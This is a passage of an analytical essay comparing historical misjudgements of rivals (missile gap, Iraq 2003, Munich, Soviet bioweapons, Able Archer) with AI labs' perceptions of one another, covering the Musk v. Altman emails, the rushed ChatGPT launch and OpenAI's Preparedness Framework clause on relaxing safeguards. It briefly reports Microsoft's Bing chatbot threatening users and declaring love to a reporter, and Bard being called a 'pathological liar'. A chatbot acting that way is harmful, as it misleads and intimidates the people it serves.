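Belfield and Ruhl call the Manhattan Project and the American rush to build ICBMs mistaken sprints. In both cases, they argue, brilliant people thought they were in a desperate race against a totalitarian enemy, hurried when they did not need to, and regretted it afterwards. A sprint can also help the rival, since without the Manhattan Project the Soviet Union would have had no American secrets to steal and would have needed longer to build its own bomb. The rush for ICBMs, they add, brought forward the day when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

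They think that some sprints are justified and that a mistaken one is not always harmful. They advise collecting a great deal of intelligence about what rivals can do and intend, and assessing it soberly.

The missile gap supports this advice well, because some officials doubted the gap at the time and better evidence disproved it. But accurate information might not have delayed the weapons for long. President Eisenhower had made the ICBM a top priority in 1955, before anyone spoke of a missile gap, and the United States kept building both kinds of weapon after learning that its fears were wrong. Belfield and Ruhl also chose two cases in which the alarm was false, so a government guided only by these cases would be badly prepared for a rival that really was arming.

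### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had some reason to think so. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s and could not account for all his old stocks. Iraq was buying aluminium tubes that could have been used in uranium centrifuges, and a defector codenamed Curveball described mobile biological laboratories. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had also found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than the agencies had realised, and analysts did not want to underestimate Iraq again.

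The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Curveball, an Iraqi informant, had made up his story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Saddam Hussein had left some doubt about his weapons partly because he was afraid of looking weak to Iran.

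Better information was available before the invasion. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for rockets, and inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002 found no stockpiles in almost four months. Robert Jervis, who studied the failure in detail, still thought the agencies' conclusions had been more plausible than the alternatives, and that the agencies' main fault was being too certain. It is also hard to show that the error caused the war. President Bush said in 2004 that he would have invaded even if he had known beforehand what he had learned since. Some of his officials had wanted to remove Saddam for years, for reasons mostly unrelated to stockpiles.

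### German rearmament

Britain was too trusting of Germany in the 1930s. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) traces this error through the archives. Until 1935, most British officials thought Germany was arming defensively and at a moderate pace, and expected Britain and its allies to stay comfortably ahead. Robert Vansittart, the senior official who was right about Hitler early on, told his colleagues in 1934 to pay attention to what the Germans said in their own speeches and books.

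By the autumn of 1936, Britain's armed forces had recognised that Germany was aiming for superiority and had corrected their view of its strength. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, took more than two years longer to correct his view of its aims. He met Hitler three times in September 1938, when Hitler was demanding the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. After the first meeting, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that "here was a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word. Several ministers pointed to Hitler's broken promises, but Britain agreed at Munich to let Germany have the territory, and Hitler took Prague six months later.

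Trust in Hitler was only part of the reason Chamberlain's government gave way over Czechoslovakia in 1938. The chiefs of staff had advised that Britain could not defend Czechoslovakia, and they expected Germany to open any war with Britain by trying to knock it out from the air. Historians now think the German air force was incapable of that at the time. The government therefore overestimated both Hitler's trustworthiness and the threat from his bombers, and both errors made it more willing to give way.

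### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned them but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

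Western governments had warnings about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American experts argued for years about whether to believe them. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

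Many of the people who worked on these weapons believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoirs that he had taken this for granted until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of a weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has suggested that the United States helped create this belief, because the FBI used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of secret American work.

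The Soviet belief that the United States was still secretly developing biological weapons was false, but it suited an organisation whose budget depended on it. Nobody has found a record showing that Soviet leaders would have stopped if they had known the truth. Accurate intelligence might not have changed much on the American side either, since Nixon gave up the weapons largely because he thought they had little military value. Still, it is easy to assume that a competitor is doing the same thing when nobody can visit its laboratories, and AI researchers could just as easily assume this about a rival's safety testing.

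### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. Historians disagree about whether he was right.

The alarming reading relies mainly on American records, many of them published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that gets government documents declassified. American eavesdroppers reported that a Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode through more than 75 interviews and concluded in 1990 that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried" and that some of their forces seemed to be preparing to strike first or hit back. It faulted American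 analysts for assuming that the Kremlin knew, as they did, that the United States would not start a war. An officer wrote in a confidential Soviet military journal in 1984 that NATO's recent exercises had been hard to tell from preparations for aggression.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles argues from Warsaw Pact archives that Soviet leaders never expected an attack. East German officers knew the script of the exercise, Able Archer 83, in advance, and an East German spy inside NATO reported no preparations for war. RYaN, the computerised warning system that supposedly raised the alarm, was still a research project, and its designers did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, met on 15 and 24 November and mostly discussed domestic business. The Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise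 moved to nuclear weapons, which would be odd if Soviet leaders had expected a nuclear strike.

Miles's argument about the Politburo is the stronger one. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader at the time, had said in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war", which was a fair assessment. But the KGB's archives remain closed, and much of the testimony Miles relies on comes from former Soviet officials recalling events long afterwards. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because some air force commanders may have been frightened while leaders in the Kremlin were not. Mistaken fear among officers who control nuclear weapons is dangerous even if their leaders are calm.

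### Which signals leaders and intelligence services notice

Yarhi-Milo studied what evidence governments use to judge a rival's intentions. She read more than 30,000 documents on Britain in the 1930s and the United States under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. She tested two standard theories, one that observers infer intentions from a rival's weapons and the other that they rely on its costly acts, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty.

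Political leaders fitted neither theory well. They rarely mentioned weapons. In February 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, gave the president a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant but did not mention Soviet military strength. Leaders did pay attention to costly acts, but disagreed about what they meant. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 convinced Carter that the Soviet Union was expansionist, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the invasion was mainly defensive. Carter also took the invasion personally, because he thought he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier.

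Personal impressions also mattered a great deal to Reagan. He met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits, came to like him and cited those meetings as evidence that Soviet aims had changed. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary until 1987, was not persuaded even when the Soviet Union accepted a missile treaty that favoured the United States and withdrew from Afghanistan. According to the theory of costly signals, such concessions should reassure a rival.

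Intelligence services judged intentions mostly by counting weapons. American agencies kept describing Gorbachev's policies as tactical until mid-1989, a year after Reagan had changed his mind. Yarhi-Milo found that the agencies' reasoning could be circular, since they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces and then used those estimates to infer intentions. Counting weapons was no better a way to predict when Germany would fight. In late 1937, the British chiefs of staff thought a German land offensive was unlikely before 1939 or 1940, which was about right, but in April 1938 they thought Germany would not be ready for war before 1942.

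If AI companies work the same way, a chief executive will judge a rival company by his personal impressions of its chief executive, while his analysts will judge it by how many chips it has. He may know his counterpart far better than Chamberlain knew Hitler, since several leaders of American labs used to work together. But Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whether the leaders she studied judged correctly. Chamberlain trusted Hitler for much the same reasons that Reagan trusted Gorbachev, and vivid impressions can make a leader either too trusting or too suspicious.

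### Why these cases give no error rate

People remember these cases because somebody was wrong and it mattered, so they are not good evidence that governments usually misjudge their rivals. The September 1961 estimate of Soviet missiles is famous for correcting an error, but few people mention its forecast that the Soviet Union would have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963. According to State Department records, American agencies put the number at 105 to 120 in October 1963, within the forecast range. Air Force intelligence had forecast about 250.

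Good decisions can also go unnoticed. During Able Archer, the American general Leonard Perroots saw that Soviet forces in Europe were on alert and chose not to raise the readiness of American forces. The advisory board later praised him for it, but the episode received a full review only because Perroots wrote a memorandum about it when he retired in 1989.

The historical record can mislead if historians write about errors more often than correct judgements. Suppose, for illustration, that a government makes 100 judgements about rivals' weapons and gets 10 wrong. If historians write about 80% of the errors but only 4% of the correct judgements, errors will make up about 69% of the recorded cases (8 out of 11.6). If the government had got 50 wrong, errors would make up 95%. Readers would find mostly errors either way, so they could not tell whether the government was usually right or right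 only half the time.

Miles points out that there are so few known nuclear scares that reinterpreting one changes our understanding of the whole record. Torigian (2021), reviewing Miles's article in *Article Review 1024*, notes that many of the most famous Cold War anecdotes are inaccurate. Khrushchev, for example, probably never banged his shoe on a table at the United Nations.

Applying these cases to AI raises further doubts. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons object that AI has many civilian uses, that private companies develop it and that it is harder to detect than a missile. Hatz replies that the comparison can still supply useful concepts and warnings, even where a nuclear policy could not be copied. In this limited way, the weapons cases are useful because they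 show that capable people can misjudge a rival for years, and that a build-up can outlast the fear that started it, but we cannot use them to estimate how likely either is at an AI company.

Calculating an error rate would require a complete list of judgements, including the unremarkable ones. A historian could compare every annual American forecast of Soviet forces with what the Soviet Union later built. A lab could do the same with its predictions of when competitors would release their next models, if it had recorded them.

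## Emails, testimony and reporting from inside the AI companies

No AI company has published its past predictions about competitors, so nobody can work out how often the companies' leaders misjudge their rivals. More limited evidence comes from a lawsuit, Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018, and in 2024 sued the company and Sam Altman, claiming that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The case made public many of the founders' private emails and texts, including what they wrote about the rival they feared most.

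Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the jury heard three weeks of testimony, deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits, so the trial did not settle who was right. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict as the court's own, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

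Lawyers on each side looked for documents that would embarrass the other, so the exhibits probably make the founders look more suspicious and quarrelsome than they usually were. Because Google was not a party to the case, the exhibits contain a great deal about what OpenAI's founders thought of Google's laboratory, DeepMind, but almost nothing that DeepMind's leaders wrote to one another. The exhibits are therefore much better evidence of what Musk believed than of whether he was wrong.

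### Why OpenAI's founders feared Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange.

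Altman's argument rested only on a forecast that somebody would build powerful AI whatever he did, and a preference about who that should be. He did not accuse Google of planning anything. Unlike the British officers behind the 1903 railway memorandum, he raised the option of nobody building the technology, though he dropped it within two sentences. If his forecast was wrong, OpenAI helped to start a race that he had considered inevitable, which would be a serious mistake but not a misreading of Google's intentions.

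Musk testified that he once asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" when he objected. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that insult, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Page may remember the conversation differently, but Musk is unlikely to have made up the insult, because the physicist Max Tegmark, who watched them argue about AI at a party, also recalled it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*.

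Musk worried even more about Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind and sold it to Google in 2014. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis, and that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at one dinner was whether Hassabis was evil, according to *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*, a trial report reposted by Digitpatrox. In a February 2016 email quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought the result would be very bad if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

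Musk had good evidence about what DeepMind could do. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed in his pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, estimated that Google Brain, a separate AI team at Google, had about 100,000 graphics chips. OpenAI had 600, so Google would still have been far ahead even if Sutskever's estimate was ten times too high. Musk also guessed, early in 2016, that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. It did not create one, but that is hardly evidence against such a modest forecast.

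Around the end of 2018, Musk told OpenAI's leaders, "In general, always overestimate competitors." An executive who follows this rule deliberately accepts less accurate estimates to avoid being surprised. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a leading team that overrates its rival cuts safety unnecessarily. But OpenAI was behind, and Musk's high opinion of Google seems to have made him give up on OpenAI. In December 2018 he put its chance of being relevant at 0% unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. By then he had left the board and was hoping to compete with Google through Tesla. OpenAI's resources did change dramatically the next year, when Microsoft invested $1 billion.

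### What Hassabis wanted

Musk was right that Hassabis meant to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hassabis has said that DeepMind had a "20 year plan" from the start, according to Big Technology's *Can Demis Hassabis Save Google?*. It is much less clear that he wanted to use AGI to rule anyone. After the emails of OpenAI's founders became public, Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at DeepMind, called most of what they wrote about the company "absolute rubbish". "We were simply scientists," he wrote in a statement published by The Decoder (2024). He added that DeepMind had opened its labs to the founders, "especially Elon", and that they had abused its openness.

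De Freitas was defending his old colleagues, but some of Hassabis's conduct fits de Freitas's account. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of selling to Google. They spent years seeking a separate legal structure for the company, arguing that no single corporation should control such powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. These efforts suggest that Hassabis shared OpenAI's worry about Google, although more independence would also have given him more control. People who know him say he regards himself as the scientist best placed to develop AI safely, which would not reassure someone who distrusted him.

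Google rearranged its AI leadership in August 2026, and Hassabis no longer heads DeepMind, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google might have found it harder to replace him if DeepMind had built AGI years before everyone else, as Musk feared it would.

Fear of DeepMind affected decisions at OpenAI. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts that on 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced itself, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everybody on the team "massive counteroffers" the next day. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later wrote that the lab had raised all salaries by $100,000 the day after it launched. The rumour was plausible, though it may not have been accurate in every detail. Musk testified that Page, Hassabis and Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin,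 did everything they could to keep Sutskever at Google.

Misperception requires four things, and the hardest to establish here is that the belief was false. The best defence of Musk is that he had reason to worry whatever Hassabis's character. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who testified as an expert for Musk's side, told the court that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage" and a growing lead, ABC News reported. If he is right, it makes sense to worry about whoever controls that company, because even decent people can change their minds, and others will eventually succeed them.

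The founders had much weaker grounds for thinking Hassabis himself was sinister. Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser close to Musk, passed on rumours that some of DeepMind's inner group met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they feared Hassabis might spy on them. In February 2018 she urged Musk to find a way to "slow Demis down", because she saw little chance of a good future otherwise. Musk doubted that he could. The founders were probably wrong about Hassabis, since nothing that has come out since supports their suspicion. But nobody can show that OpenAI would have moved more slowly if its founders had trusted him, because they would still have feared Google.

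### What Hassabis did not know about OpenAI

The clearest case in the emails of someone misreading a rival's intentions is Hassabis's mistake about OpenAI. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk that he had seen him and Altman praising open-source AI in interviews. He said that giving AI away was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and might be very dangerous, and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces his message and what happened next.

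Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Sutskever largely agreed with Hassabis. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought publishing everything was useful in the meantime, partly for recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

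Hassabis mistook OpenAI's public position for its real plan, and the two labs disagreed less than he thought. OpenAI's founders could have corrected him, but the exhibits include no such reply, and a candid one would have undercut their pitch to recruits. Fearon's explanation of why rivals don't tell each other the truth fits this case well. However, nothing suggests that the mistake sped DeepMind up, so the case fails the part of the test that matters most for racing.

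OpenAI's founders also tried to look stronger than they were. In November 2015 Musk urged Brockman to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI announced the $1 billion but said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Musk contributed $38 million in the early years, according to OPB, and OpenAI has said that other donors gave more than $90 million. A competitor who noticed only the $1 billion figure would have greatly overestimated OpenAI's funding.

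### The same fear of Musk

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed far more money than a nonprofit could raise, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company. Altman testified that Musk first asked for 90% of the equity and later for less, but always for a majority (Arab News, *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*). On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a letter explaining why they could not go through with the deal.

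They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but during the negotiations he had shown them that it mattered a great deal to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Musk had argued that their ability to quit was their best protection. They replied that once the company was close to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it, so a threat to leave would lose its force.

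They then wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", and that it would therefore be a bad idea to design a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

Musk replied the same afternoon that this was "the final straw", and he stopped funding OpenAI until its founders would commit to staying. A week earlier, he had written that he would have control at first but "this will change quickly", because he planned a board of a dozen or more people. Altman testified that Musk would not promise this in a contract. He also testified that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

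Sutskever and Brockman had better grounds for fearing Musk than Musk had for fearing Hassabis. They knew Musk, they had watched him bargain, and by Altman's account he had turned down an easy way to reassure them. They allowed that he might be sincere, but worried that he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". Their fear does not count as misperception, because it was a judgement about what power could do to someone, and no fact about Musk's intentions in 2017 could have disproved it.

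In the letter, Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not raised the question of control sooner. An undated note among the exhibits, whose author is uncertain, mentions both "race dynamics" with Hassabis and the attraction of becoming "kings of this industry". Fear of a rival was never these people's only motive, and they may not have known how much of their hurry came from it.

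Altman may have misread Musk after Musk left OpenAI. He testified that Musk had abandoned the company, and he attributed this to jealousy. Musk gave a different reason in his 2018 emails, writing that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Musk could also have been jealous, but attributing his departure to his character when he had given a strategic reason in writing looks very much like the attribution error that Jones and Harris studied.

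The quarrel led Musk to found a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI got the money it needed from Microsoft. OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep AGI out of any one person's hands. The obvious way to do that was to set up another lab, but adding labs makes it harder for all of them to slow down together.

### The rumour that hurried ChatGPT

In the autumn of 2022 OpenAI was preparing to release its next model, GPT-4, early the following year. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in February 2023 that executives had told staff in mid-November 2022 to put out a chatbot based on an older model within two weeks, and that some of the executives worried a competitor would upstage them. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that rumours had been spreading inside OpenAI about a chatbot at Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff. OpenAI released ChatGPT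 on 30 November 2022.

Both reports rely on unnamed insiders, and nobody has published a message in which Altman states what he believed at the time. Whether OpenAI's leaders were mistaken depends on which version of the rumour they accepted:

| What OpenAI's leaders may have believed | What was true in November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic had built a chatbot | True. Anthropic had trained the first version of its model, Claude, that spring |
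| Anthropic was about to release it to the public | Apparently false. Anthropic was holding Claude back and did not offer it generally until March 2023 |
| Some competitor might soon release a good chatbot | Reasonable. Character.AI had opened its chatbots to the public in September, and Meta put a science model, Galactica, online on 15 November, though it withdrew the demo within three days |

The rumour was right about Anthropic's capability but premature about its plans. It is less certain that the false part drove OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's executives also wanted to see how people used a chatbot so that they could improve GPT-4, and they would have had reason to fear being upstaged even if Anthropic had not existed. OpenAI kept testing GPT-4 until March 2023, so the model it hurried to release was an older and weaker one. The rumour may have brought the chatbot's release forward by a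 few weeks or months, but no one has shown that it shortened the testing of OpenAI's best system.

OpenAI's leaders made a larger mistake about the consequences of releasing ChatGPT. They described it to staff as a "low-key research preview", and the highest guess in an office betting pool was that it would attract 100,000 users in its first week. It had a million after five days. An executive who expected so few users would have seen little danger of starting a race.

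### A signal that did not arrive

Anthropic has said that it chose to use Claude for safety research in 2022 instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to speed up the development of AI. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the delay as a costly signal. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to release a chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

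OpenAI could not see that Anthropic was holding back, whereas a rival in Kydd's model can see such restraint. From outside, a lab that quietly holds back a finished model looks like one with nothing to release or, if rumours get out, one about to launch. Anthropic explained its decision only in March 2023, in the middle of a long document on its website, and Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought this had ensured that hardly anyone noticed.

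An earlier announcement might not have worked either. Anthropic would have had to reveal that it had a strong chatbot, which was what OpenAI's leaders were nervous about, and those leaders would have had little reason to believe a promise to hold it back. Even a believable promise might not have slowed OpenAI, because if launching alone is worth more than launching together, learning that a rival will wait makes a launch more attractive. The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it appears, since the company was small and nobody knew how popular chatbots would be. Dario Amodei later told Time that he suspected waiting had been right but that the choice was not clear-cut.

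Altman took the description of the signal in *Decoding Intentions* as an attack. The paper, which Toner co-wrote while on OpenAI's board, compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Altman complained to colleagues that criticism from a director could harm the company while federal regulators were investigating it, The New York Times reported. His complaint had some merit, given a director's duties. Toner was not a neutral judge of the two labs, and a month later she voted to dismiss him.

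The ChatGPT launch is the closest case in the public record to a misperception that made a lab move sooner, but it only partly meets the four conditions. The evidence for the belief is second-hand, half of the belief was true, OpenAI had no obvious way to check the other half, and the launch had other causes.

### How Google and Microsoft reacted

Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT relies on, according to Big Technology. Before ChatGPT's release, Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public, partly for fear of embarrassment. Within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management had declared a "code red", The New York Times reported. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Bard made a mistake about a space telescope in its first advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market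 value in a day.

There is evidence that haste overrode caution at Google. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that some employees who had tested Bard urged the company not to launch it, and that one had called it a "pathological liar". Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority.

This haste is hard to blame on a false belief about OpenAI. Google's managers could use ChatGPT themselves, and they were right that it was good and popular. If they misjudged anything about their rivals, it was earlier, when they seem to have assumed they could wait. They sped up when they learned the truth, as the American government did after Sputnik. They may then have overestimated the immediate threat to Google's search business, whose revenue kept growing, but that would have been a mistake about customers rather than about OpenAI.

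Microsoft had a similar experience in 2019, when Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Nadella and Bill Gates in an email that he had once been dismissive of the AI work at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. He had become "very, very worried" after looking into how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI the next month. The email, which became public in an antitrust case against Google, is unusually good evidence of a private belief, and Scott's belief that Microsoft was behind appears to have been correct.

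By 2023 Microsoft was openly racing for profit. It launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, the day after Google announced Bard, and told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", meaning Google. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft restricted the chatbot to short conversations because it had generated a declaration of love to a reporter and threats to other users. Nadella was trying to provoke a rival whose position he understood well, so better information about Google would not have prevented any of this.

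### The founders of Anthropic and their old employer

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until December 2020. He and six others who left around then founded Anthropic. OpenAI's announcement of his departure was friendly, and Altman looked forward to a "collaborative relationship" with their new project.

Amodei has since said that people misunderstand why he left OpenAI. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied leaving because of the Microsoft deal or because OpenAI had started selling products, which he had helped it do. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when he and people he trusted could pursue their own. He was blunter in a 2025 interview with Big Technology, where he said that the leaders of an AI company must be trustworthy and sincere, because otherwise the people working for them are contributing to something bad.

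Several people who later worked closely with Altman reached a similar judgement. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written a memo to OpenAI's board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, and that Toner testified about Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight. Toner has also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever and Brockman had already told Altman in the 2017 letter that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements and did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive.

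Altman told the court that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and he has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection of events. A law firm that reviewed his dismissal for OpenAI found that trust between him and the board had broken down, but concluded in 2024 that his conduct did not require his removal and that worries about product safety had not caused it. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Sutskever himself signed a letter supporting Altman's return, though he testified that he did so to try to save the company.

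The people who testified against Altman had grievances, and some had lost their jobs in the dispute. Anthropic also stood to gain, because while Altman was out, OpenAI's board asked it about a merger that might have put Amodei in charge of both companies. Still, the complaints come from people with different interests, and Sutskever put his in writing before he had lost anything. The complaints make it reasonable to doubt Altman's candour, but they are weaker evidence about what Anthropic's founders knew in 2020, because most concern later years.

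Someone can also doubt a man's candour without thinking that his company will be careless with a dangerous model, and only the second belief would justify starting a rival lab on safety grounds. The strongest case for the founders is again about incentives. They could expect a company that needed billions of dollars from investors to come under pressure to release its models early, whoever ran it, and ChatGPT's two-week launch confirmed that expectation.

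But Anthropic needs billions of dollars too. By April 2023 it was telling investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute have since found that it, like its competitors, weakened its pledge to pause. If lenders, investors and customers put the same pressure on both labs, the founders may have attributed to Altman's character some behavior that his circumstances explain. Outsiders could test this by comparing how the labs respond to that pressure, for instance how long each tests a finished model when the other has just released one, but neither lab has published enough information to make the comparison.

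It has not been shown that Anthropic's founders misjudged Altman, but their judgement plainly changed what they did. It led them to start another frontier lab, which held back a chatbot in 2022 and whose existence helped persuade OpenAI not to hold back its own. In February 2026 Altman accused Anthropic of wanting to control what people do with AI, a suspicion much like the one OpenAI's founders once had of Hassabis and Musk.

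## Safety policies and public statements that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic have published safety policies that make their own obligations depend partly on what competitors do. Someone at each company therefore has to judge what competitors are doing, and a mistake could lead the company to lower its own standards.

### OpenAI's clause about other developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

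When it published the framework in April 2025, OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The framework itself goes further and also covers a rival that has only developed such a system. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It may then relax its own safeguards only if all of these hold:

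- OpenAI judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It remains more protective than the rival and shares information to prove it.

The clause has a sensible rationale. If Birch has already released a model that helps amateurs make a known biological weapon, Alder protects few people by withholding the same knowledge. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still singled out the clause. A second unsafe model can add to the danger, for instance by reaching people who never used the first.

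OpenAI itself judges the rival's conduct. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI's leaders, makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group's evidence about other companies consists of their releases and "any public evidence of the safeguards" they apply. The group considers this evidence, as part of the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A low opinion of a rival could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without triggering the clause or its requirement to tell the public.

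Public evidence is thin when a rival keeps its safeguards secret. Suppose Alder thinks it 60% likely that Birch has comparable safeguards. Of companies that have them, 40% publish nothing, to avoid helping attackers, and of companies that lack them, 90% publish nothing. When Birch publishes nothing, the probability that it has comparable safeguards falls to

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.4

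Silence should make Alder more suspicious, but 0.4 is nowhere near rigorous confirmation that Birch is careless.

A promise to stay more protective than the rival would prevent a race to the bottom if labs read each other correctly. Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, have both made this promise, and each has safeguards worth 8 on a scale of 10. With accurate information, neither has any reason to change them. Now suppose each rates the other's safeguards three points too low and lowers its own to one point above that estimate, believing throughout that it is the safer company. Alder puts Birch at 5 and drops to 6. Birch then puts Alder at 3 and drops to 4, after which Alder puts Birch at 1 and drops to 2.

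OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a companion document on legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The clause may therefore change.

### Anthropic's revised pledge

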